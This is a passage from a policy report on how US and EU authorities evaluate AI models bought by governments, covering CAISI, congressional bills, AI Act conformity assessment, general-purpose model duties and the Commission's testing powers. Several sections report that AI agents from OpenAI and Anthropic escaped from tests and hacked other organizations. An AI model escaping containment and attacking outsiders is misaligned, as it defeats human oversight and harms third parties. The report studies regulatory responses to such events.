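| New closed model | Covered if the developer has signed | Covered if the NSA designates it and the developer takes part |
| Open model | No agreement needed once the weights are public | Excluded |
| Version altered for the military | Unclear, especially if the public never gets it | Unclear |
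| Model used only inside a laboratory | Not clearly covered | Probably not covered, unless the developer volunteers it |

A developer may retrain a model to refuse fewer military requests, or build a version only for classified networks. If CAISI has already tested the original, its results would give some indication of the new version's underlying abilities but would not show how retraining had changed its behavior. CAISI is also poorly placed to test the new version on real intelligence reports, because its mandate covers only unclassified evaluations. The Pentagon did test each new Claude model before approving it for classified use, but the published evidence does not connect those tests to CAISI.

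The NSA could do this work, since it has the clearances and belongs to the department that would use the model. It is separate from most project teams, but it also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review gives agencies time to examine both offensive and defensive applications. An NSA finding that a model is highly capable could therefore make the Pentagon more eager to buy it.

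The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's approach, warns that the best models are often available only to a developer's staff. It estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the public ones. The 30-day window depends on a planned release, so a developer could use a more capable model internally for months without submitting it. Developers can ask whether the order covers a model still under development, but the order does not specify whether the government would then test it.

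An agency cannot buy a model that is never released, but it might buy software that the model helped write. Early testing would also give CAISI or the NSA more time to warn agencies about new forms of attack. The institute proposes that companies disclose any model that matches or exceeds their own best results on the classified benchmark, even if they do not plan to release it.

NIST's newer testing program may be more useful to an ordinary buyer. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026 and will supply exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. If "exclusive" means that developers cannot see the questions beforehand, their models cannot have trained on the answers. A benefits agency could learn more from a reliable score for summarizing documents than from a classified score for hacking.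 The agency would still need to try the model on its own letters, and no purchasing rule requires it to use the platform.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing the voluntary arrangement with law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which Congress had passed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

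| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Development of a frontier model, with no binding federal safety standards | Planned release of an advanced model | Frontier development within a company |
| Evaluator | Evaluations under the new regulator | Evaluations under the new regulator | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Government may block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Government may block a dangerous model and limit how fast capabilities grow |
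| Would it reach a model supplied only to the military? | Possibly, depending on its definition of a covered model | Possibly not, if "release" means release to the public | Probably, unless Congress exempts military work |

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants civilians to lead oversight of frontier AI, according to Fortune (2026). The bill would give evaluators a firmer legal position than CAISI has now. But without binding standards, they might show that a model was dangerous and then have to argue about how much danger is acceptable. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI systems to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

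Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create the clearest power to block a release, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. But if a company built a model solely for the Pentagon and delivered it over a classified network, its lawyers could argue that this was not a release and needed no approval. Congress could close that loophole by defining release as giving access to anyone outside the company.

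The SAFE AI Act draft depends less on that definition. Evaluators working inside a company could see a model, even one intended for the military, before it had any customer. They would need security clearances once the work became classified, and the Pentagon would probably resist letting a Commerce official block a system it wanted. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to test a model regardless of the customer. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

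The Banks-Gillibrand bill would certainly reach companies with large defense deals, but it asks them for reports rather than for a test.

### One test for every buyer

A central test makes good use of scarce expertise and avoids repeated work. Developers are also more likely to give a version of a model without safeguards to one expert body than to dozens of agencies.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark as its foundation. The James Madison Institute prefers voluntary testing. It notes that developers can already share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release without new legislation, and warns that future administrations would turn a mandatory checkpoint into a political tool. The events of June support the warning about political power, but also show that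 an administration can gain that power without a statute.

A central tester cannot foresee every use of a model, so each agency would still need to test its own use even if testing the model were mandatory. Developers can also refuse a voluntary test or limit what they submit. After June, few large American companies would refuse without a strong reason. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source as saying that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and TechTarget questions how voluntary it will be for vendors bidding for federal contracts. That pressure is weaker for a developer that does not want government business, and even weaker for one in China.

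Agencies could use their purchasing power more openly by requiring a recent CAISI test from anyone who offers them a frontier model. The five companies with agreements could meet this condition fairly easily, and CAISI could give buyers an unclassified summary. The condition would need an exception to the usual commercial terms. CAISI would also have to offer the test to smaller developers, who could otherwise lose sales only because they lack an agreement.

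## The EU AI Act when a public authority buys a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act regulates the sale and use of AI systems, not the contracts under which governments buy them. It excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. For most high-risk systems that civilian authorities buy, the provider carries out the conformity assessment, which is meant to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. No one outside the company has to test the system.

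Suppose a social affairs ministry wants software that reads housing benefit applications, compares them with income records and recommends whether a caseworker should grant each one. The Act's high-risk rules will apply to such software from December 2, 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the date from August 2, 2026.

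### Why the benefits software is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas, including hiring, policing and border control. Point 5(a) covers systems intended for use by public authorities, or companies acting on their behalf, to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

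The ministry's software falls under point 5(a) even though a caseworker makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a nearly identical example, a system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer. In the United States, by contrast, the Department of Homeland Security relied partly on officers' checks when it decided that its address-finding tool, ELITE, was not high-impact. Splitting the software into modules would not avoid the EU's high-risk category either, because the Commission would treat modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

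The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because a caseworker could ask it about a claim. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that a user who uses such a tool for a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's obligations. A ministry that told its staff to assess claims with a general chatbot might therefore have to carry out the conformity assessment itself.

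The chatbot's original provider would normally have to give the ministry documentation and technical access for testing. But under the Omnibus, the provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Chatbot companies have an obvious reason to include this ban in their terms, and a ministry that ignored it could become responsible for a system it cannot inspect.

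The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. They will not be binding. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which set out the general principles, note that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### How the provider assesses itself

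Before selling the benefits software, the company must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 43 of the Act then requires a conformity assessment. For every area of Annex III except biometrics, the company follows a procedure called "internal control", which Annex VI sets out in three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act.
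2. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the software meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation.

The company then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the symbol manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU rules. An official who knows the mark from medical devices might assume that an outside body had assessed the software. If a notified body had taken part in the conformity assessment, its identification number would follow the mark.

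Under self-assessment, the company must test the software against measures and thresholds that it chooses in advance, and it must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. It might report that the software agrees with 95 percent of past decisions, even if caseworkers had wrongly refused many of those applicants. If the company later makes a substantial modification, it must do a new conformity assessment, again by itself.

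The ministry could not get a notified body's assessment under the Act even if the company were willing. The Omnibus lists codes for the kinds of AI a notified body may assess. The European Parliament and Council included only regulated products and biometric systems, so no organization can currently become a notified body for benefits software.

### When a biometric system needs a notified body

Point 1 of Annex III lists three kinds of biometric system as high-risk: those that identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive characteristics, or infer their emotions. It does not include a program that only confirms that an applicant's face matches an identity card. If the ministry also wanted software to detect anxiety in applicants' voices during telephone interviews, that software would count as emotion recognition, and the provider might need a notified body to assess it.

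The answer depends mainly on harmonized standards, the technical standards that European standards organizations write at the Commission's request. A biometric provider that has fully applied them, or "common specifications" that the Commission has issued instead, may choose internal control. It must use a notified body in any of these situations:

- No harmonized standards exist and no common specifications are available.
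- A harmonized standard exists, but the provider has not applied it or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist in place of a standard, but the provider has not applied them.
- The EU has published a standard with a restriction. In this case the notified body is needed only for the restricted part.

If the rules applied today, nearly every biometric provider would need a notified body to assess its system. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the standards organizations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonized standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. As more standards appear, more biometric providers will be able to assess their own systems, so outside assessment may become rarer.

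A notified body can examine a product much more deeply than most government buyers. It reviews the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and can obtain the data used for training and testing. It must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model, including its parameters. The provider cannot sell the system without the notified body's certificate, so this review is one of the few independent checks that can stop deployment.

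The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, as American cloud companies do with their security assessors. But when the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator, the market surveillance authority, takes the notified body's place. The Omnibus adds another exception for most systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider or a company in the same group developed. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment these systems need, and the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which the provider still pays.

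### What the ministry has to do

The provider of the benefits software must register it in a public EU database before selling it. The ministry must then register its own use, and must not use the software if the provider's entry is missing. Nobody has to approve either entry, so registration is not evidence that the software works.

As the deployer, the ministry must also follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the software and make sure the data it feeds in are relevant and representative. It must monitor the software, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that AI is helping to decide their claims. If it has reason to think the software presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority.

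Article 27 requires the ministry to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the software. The assessment describes how and how often the ministry will use the software, who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer. It also explains how staff will oversee the software and what the ministry will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The ministry sends the results to the market surveillance authority and puts a summary in the EU database.

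The ministry writes this assessment itself, so it is not an independent evaluation. The ministry may rely on the provider's existing assessment in similar cases, and it does not need the regulator's approval. Article 27 does not require it to test the software. The American rules for high-impact AI are stricter here, since they require agencies to test before deployment and have another staff member review the impact assessment. The European assessment is due before deployment rather than before purchase, so the ministry may have signed a five-year contract before it writes down the risks.

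Under the Omnibus, the ministry can refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them, and the AI Office will supply a questionnaire. These changes will save time, but they may also make it easier to complete the paperwork without much thought.

The Omnibus could also help the ministry look for discrimination. Deployers of high-risk systems may now, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. The ministry could check whether the software recommends refusal more often for one ethnic group than for others with similar incomes. However, the European Parliament and Council state that this provision does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

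### When a provider decides its software is exempt

Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk because it does not pose a significant risk of harm. The system must meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepares for a later assessment. According to the European Commission, if the system meets a condition, the provider does not need to assess its risk separately.

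A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, finances or reliability. Software that predicts which applicants will commit fraud could therefore never qualify for the exemption.

The Commission's draft shows how small differences between tools in the same benefits office could affect their classification.

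| Tool | Classification in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags possible errors or fraud for a caseworker to investigate | High-risk | A flag can delay or prevent a payment |
| Answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk | The answers influence the decision |
| Looks up facts about an applicant, such as age | Exempt | The tool does not evaluate the facts |
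| Summarizes medical reports that a caseworker uses to decide a claim | Exempt | The tool only summarizes, and the caseworker must review the relevant information |
| Chooses which caseworker should handle a claim | Not on the Annex III list | The tool does not evaluate eligibility |

The exemption for medical summaries is hard to justify. The Commission assumes that the caseworker will check the reports before deciding, but the provider has to judge whether the exemption applies before selling the system, when it cannot know how carefully each office will check.

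Exempt systems must still appear in the EU database. The Commission had proposed ending this requirement, but the EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The final Omnibus keeps the registration but shortens it. The provider must identify itself and the system, describe the system's purpose and status, and name the Article 6(3) condition it relies on. It no longer has to summarize its reasons for claiming the exemption or list the countries where it has sold the system.

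A journalist or welfare charity will therefore be able to see that a company called its tool "preparatory", but not why. The company must document its full reasoning before sale, and national authorities can ask for it. If a market surveillance authority disagrees, it can order the company to comply with the high-risk rules, and can fine the company if it misclassified the tool to avoid them. But the shorter public entry gives outsiders less information to bring to the authority.

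### How long existing software can wait

The high-risk rules start on different dates, and systems already on the market get extra time.

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| New system on the Annex III list, such as benefits software | December 2, 2027 |
| New high-risk system in a regulated product | August 2, 2028 |
| Existing system for private users | When its design changes significantly after the relevant date above |
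| Existing system for public authorities | When its design changes significantly, and in any case by August 2, 2030 |

The rule for existing systems depends on when the provider sold the first unit of a particular type and model, according to the European Parliament and Council. If the company sold one copy of the benefits software in November 2027, the ministry could buy an identical copy in 2029 and use it until August 2030 without a conformity assessment. The ministry could also put off its own fundamental rights assessment. The Omnibus moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027, which gave companies 16 more months to put products on the market under the old rules.

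A company that frequently changes its software may lose this protection sooner. Routine fixes would probably not count as a significant design change, but replacing the underlying model might. This gives the company a reason to postpone improvements that would bring its product under the new rules.

The lawmakers had good reasons for the delay. Without standards, companies would have had to guess how regulators would interpret requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy, and many countries had been slow to set up their authorities. But errors in benefits software can harm applicants as much in 2028 as in 2031, and a ministry that wants to protect them earlier has to write those protections into the contract.

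### What the ministry can require in the contract

EU procurement law lets the ministry demand an outside check that the AI Act does not require. Under Article 44 of Directive 2014/24/EU, the main law on public contracts, a buyer can require a test report or certificate from an accredited conformity assessment body, which need not be a notified body under the AI Act. The report or certificate can serve as proof that a product meets the technical specifications, award criteria or contract conditions.

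The ministry could specify, for example, that the software must not wrongly recommend refusal in more than one of every 100 test cases. It could then require bidders to submit an accredited laboratory's report on their results. If it asked for a certificate from a particular laboratory, it would also have to accept certificates from equivalent laboratories.

If a bidder cannot get a report in time through no fault of its own, the ministry must accept other suitable proof, such as the manufacturer's technical file, provided it shows that the product meets the requirement. Laboratories with experience of testing benefits decisions are probably scarce, so bidders may often rely on this exception. The ministry could reduce the problem by announcing the requirement early, or by hiring a university to test the leading bids on old cases whose correct outcomes it already knows.

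Public buyers can also use the EU model contractual clauses for AI, which procurement specialists developed with the Commission's support. The clauses are voluntary, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version turns many of the Act's requirements into promises to the buyer and includes a right to audit the supplier's compliance. The ministry could add these clauses to a contract now, years before the Act would require the same things, and appoint an independent auditor. It would still have to define acceptable performance for housing benefit, which general clauses cannot do.

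These powers give the ministry a better starting position than an American agency that buys a chatbot on the vendor's usual commercial terms. But there appear to be no EU-wide figures on how often authorities require Article 44 reports for AI or use the model clauses. GAO's study of American purchases suggests that legal powers may not be enough, because officials often had trouble deciding what to test.

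On September 9, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing three procurement directives with one regulation that would apply directly in every member state, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026). ANCE (2026), an Italian construction association, says the target for concluding negotiations is the last quarter of 2027. Article 44 remains in force in the meantime.

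Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU legislation, gives the proposal's full title in *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser* (2026). The title lists the laws the proposal would amend, including the Cyber Resilience Act but not the AI Act. The reform could therefore change what a ministry may ask of bidders, but it would probably leave the provider's self-assessment unchanged.

### Should the provider be allowed to assess itself?

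When legislators passed the AI Act in 2024, they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". They explained that existing certifiers had experience mainly in product safety, and that systems such as benefits software involve different risks. Requiring outside assessment for every Annex III system could have left companies waiting for the few qualified bodies, and small suppliers would have struggled most to pay the fees.

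A notified body might also be poorly placed to judge the ministry's software, because housing benefit rules differ between countries and change often, and the ministry's staff know them best. An outside certificate could encourage the ministry to skip its own checks.

Defenders of self-assessment can also point out that market surveillance gives the provider a reason to be honest. National authorities can demand documents and data, order a company to correct or withdraw a system, and fine the company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the company also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises it instead and can inspect its premises, order access to the system and appoint independent experts. An equality body or another authority that protects fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organize a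 test if the documents are not enough to determine whether the system has violated those rights. Such a test could be an independent evaluation of the benefits software.

But this evaluation would probably come after people had lost money. If the ministry handled 200,000 applications a year and the software caused 1 percent to be wrongly refused, 2,000 households would lose their benefit in the first year. Many would not appeal, and those who did might not know that the software was at fault. The authority would have little reason to investigate until someone noticed a pattern.

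Relying on later supervision is also harder to justify because the supervisors are not ready. The European Parliament and Council cite delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If those authorities are still short of staff in December 2027, companies will assess themselves with little risk of inspection.

The shortage of qualified assessors is a problem, but it will persist if nobody has to hire them. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to other areas of Annex III without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough bodies are available. It could begin with systems that help decide large numbers of benefit claims, and require assessors to test these systems on real cases from the country where the ministry will use them.

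## The EU AI Act when a frontier model is reached through an API

The company that sells benefits software is responsible for the finished system but may have built it on another company's model. The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose AI models. A developer must follow them once it offers a model on the EU market, including through an API, no matter which civilian customers buy access. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them for large-scale risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to test these models itself, while CAISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees.

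### Why API access counts as placing a model on the market

A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The customer does not need to receive a copy. The Act's preamble lists APIs, software libraries, downloads and physical copies as ways of placing a model on the market.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) take the same approach. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

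Article 2 of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers developers inside and outside the EU. OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI therefore have the same duties when they sell API access to the city of Lyon.

One European customer is enough to trigger the duties, whatever the price or type of contract. But the duties concern the model in general, so the developer does not have to run a new test when Lyon buys access or finds a new use for it.

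The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) to train, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). Developers of such models must normally document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

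These duties began on August 2, 2025. Developers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2, 2027, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model, so a developer might argue that the 2027 deadline also applies to a 2026 update of an older model.

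### Duties for models with systemic risk

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

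Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against attack.

The risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

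Article 55 also does not require an outside evaluator. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Microsoft also signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators. All four companies that received Pentagon prototype agreements in 2025 have accepted those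 rules. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Companies that do not sign must find another way to show the AI Office that they meet their legal duties.

Under the code, qualified independent evaluators must test a model with systemic risk in addition to the developer's own staff. There are two exceptions:

1. **The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.** The earlier model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the code appeared. The new model must not create materially different risks or score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. The developer must also know of no other difference that is likely to increase the risk.
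2. **The developer cannot appoint qualified evaluators.** It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception should be hard to use for a major new release, since a developer usually releases a new frontier model because it scores higher. It is more useful for small or cheap versions. The second is easier to abuse, because a developer could offer so little time or access that every serious evaluator declined.

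The developer also chooses the evaluators, so the AI Office is working on a system for scoring their skill and independence. The office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organizations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A strict reading of "financial" could exclude anyone the developer pays, and the EU would then need another way to fund the tests.

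Under the code, evaluators cannot block a release. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends a report to the AI Office. Customers do not receive the full report, so a city may know that outsiders tested the model it uses but not what they found.

The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident: two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

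### The AI Office's power to test a model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the Office may do this to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

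Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, including everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare the model for a particular test.

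The Commission may hire outside experts who, unlike the evaluators under the code, work for the regulator. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months.

After a bad result, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or recall it. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement. Fines have the same ceiling as those for high-risk systems, according to figures in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). However, a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

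These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office began by asking for documents. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The EU's AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents escaped from tests and hacked other organizations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

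By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This suggests that the Commission had not yet used Article 92 against either company, and no test of another developer's model had become public.

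The AI Office has good reasons to start with documents. A developer's records may answer a question more quickly than a new test, and Article 92 allows a compliance test only if the requested information is insufficient. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice". The office may also lack the staff to do more. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They have to supervise every frontier developer that sells in Europe.

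### A city chatbot that starts ranking applicants

Suppose a city uses a frontier model's API to build a chatbot that answers residents' questions about housing. The city must make sure residents know they are talking to an AI, but the chatbot is not high-risk. A year later, the housing office starts using the chatbot to rank applications for public housing by need.

The ranking makes the system high-risk because it helps a public authority decide who gets an essential service. The exemptions for minor tasks do not apply because the system profiles people. Someone other than the model's developer will usually have to take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

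| How the city got the ranking system | Provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|
| City staff built the chatbot and gave it the new task | The city, because it put its own system into service for this purpose |
| A contractor sold the city a chatbot for answering questions, and the city used it for ranking | The city, because Article 25 transfers the role to whoever changes the purpose |
| A contractor sells a ranking tool under its own name | The contractor |
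| A contractor built a ranking tool to order, and the city put it into service under the city's name | The city |

If the city is the provider, it has to carry out the conformity assessment itself once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. It must show that it has managed the risks, that the system is accurate enough to rank applicants, and that staff can oversee the results. It must also keep technical documentation that explains how the system uses the outside model.

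The city can do much of this through the API. For example, it could take 1,000 old applications, change only the applicants' names to suggest a different ethnic origin, and submit both versions. If 80 applicants dropped more than ten places, and repeated runs with the original names produced much smaller changes, the city would have strong evidence of bias. It could also compare the rankings with those of experienced caseworkers.

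However, the city could not tell whether the bias came from the model's original training or from the developer's later adjustments. Nor would it know whether the model had trained on similar cases. It might also miss later changes to the model behind the API unless the contract guaranteed a fixed version or advance notice.

Article 53 requires the developer to give customers who build on its model information about the model's capabilities and limits. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. But a single city has little influence over a developer with millions of customers, and the information provided under Article 53 is general and may not mention housing. If the developer withholds information that the Act requires, the city can complain to the AI Office through a channel for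 those who build on general-purpose models.

### Running or retraining an open-weight model

The city could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. The developer would still be the model's provider, because it placed the model on the market by publishing the weights. The city would remain responsible for the ranking system.

Open weights solve some of the city's testing problems. The city can keep the version it tested for as long as it likes and let a university examine the model's internal workings without asking the developer. Applicants' files also stay on the city's computers.

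But the city may receive less documentation, because developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide information to those who build on them unless the model has systemic risk. Recalling a dangerous model would also be less effective, because the Commission could order the developer to stop distributing it but could not easily find every copy.

The city might also "fine-tune" the model by training it further on local housing decisions. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* notes that someone who modifies a model can become its provider. Under the guidelines, this generally happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the city cannot find out or estimate the original amount, it can use a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk.

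A city is very unlikely to reach that figure. Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters (the learned values) and each token of text. If the city fine-tuned a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 million tokens, it would need about 3 × 10^19 operations:

6 × 100 billion × 50 million = 3 × 10^19

The threshold is about 100,000 times higher, so small users don't have to evaluate a frontier model just because they fine-tuned it on local rules. But a small amount of fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, so the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. The city would have to test the ranking system again after fine-tuning, but nobody would have to repeat the evaluation for cyberattacks or weapons.

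### Models used only inside the developer's company

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers told reporters that the Act therefore does not cover testing. If they are right, the AI Office may have no power over a model that escapes from a laboratory before release, even if the model attacks a European company.

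People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger if the developer was already selling the model than if nobody outside the company had used it, because the exclusion covers only research before a model reaches the market. The Commission can point out that some duties begin before release, since developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But that notice does not itself give the Commission the right to test the model.

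A developer could also keep a finished model for internal use, such as writing the software it sells. The Act's preamble exempts purely internal use only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, and it says the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. A court could therefore decide that the Act covers a model that writes most of a developer's code. However, the preamble is not binding, and the AI Office would first have to learn how the company uses the model.

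### Versions that developers withhold from Europe

A developer can avoid these duties by not offering a particular model in the EU. This protects European users from the model's mistakes, but people elsewhere could still use it to attack European computer systems. The AI Office could not use Article 92 to examine a model that isn't offered in the EU, though the developer might offer access voluntarily. According to Pisonero Hernández, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model.

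Outsiders may not know which model versions the rules cover. After the escapes, a Commission spokesperson declined to say which versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A limited release would probably still fall under the rules, since giving even one European bank early access supplies the model for use in the EU.

The guidelines also cover a contractor that uses a model whose developer has clearly excluded the European market. If the contractor builds that model into software and sells the software to the city, it becomes the model's provider. It must then evaluate a model that it did not train and may have access to only through an API. Few contractors could do this, so the rule mainly gives them a reason to choose a different model.

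### When the terms forbid high-risk use

A developer that sells a ready-made chatbot may forbid customers to use it for decisions about housing. Like the ministry that assessed claims with a general chatbot, a city that ignores the ban becomes the provider and may get no help from the chatbot company. The model's developer must still meet its duties under Articles 53 and 55, because those depend on placing the model on the market.

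Such a ban can be reasonable. A developer cannot prepare a general chatbot for every country's housing law, and a clear warning may lead the city to buy a specialized product. But the company cannot rely on small print while its sales staff promote the chatbot to housing offices, because under the Act, a product's intended purpose also depends on advertising and sales statements.

The case is harder when a caseworker starts using the chatbot to rank applicants without telling anyone. The city may not realize it has become a provider, so it will not register or assess the system. If it finds out, it cannot ask the chatbot company for help without admitting it broke the company's terms. The company might notice the use in its records, but investigating would cost money and could lose it a customer.

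National authorities can order the city to stop, but each country decides to what extent it will fine public bodies. The city is better placed to catch the problem early by taking the same precautions an American benefits agency could, such as sampling staff prompts.

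## The European exclusion for defence and national security

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems that are only for military, defence or national security purposes. An army can therefore use such a system without the conformity assessment, registration or fundamental rights assessment that a housing office would need. It is less clear whether the model inside the system is also exempt. EU procurement law and the law of war still apply to many military purchases, but neither requires independent testing of AI.

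### What "exclusively" means

The exclusion depends on what a system is for, not on who operates it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a private company that runs live face recognition for an intelligence agency. The Act does not apply to that use. By the same logic, a defense ministry has no general exemption, and the Act would probably apply if it used software to decide veterans' housing benefits.

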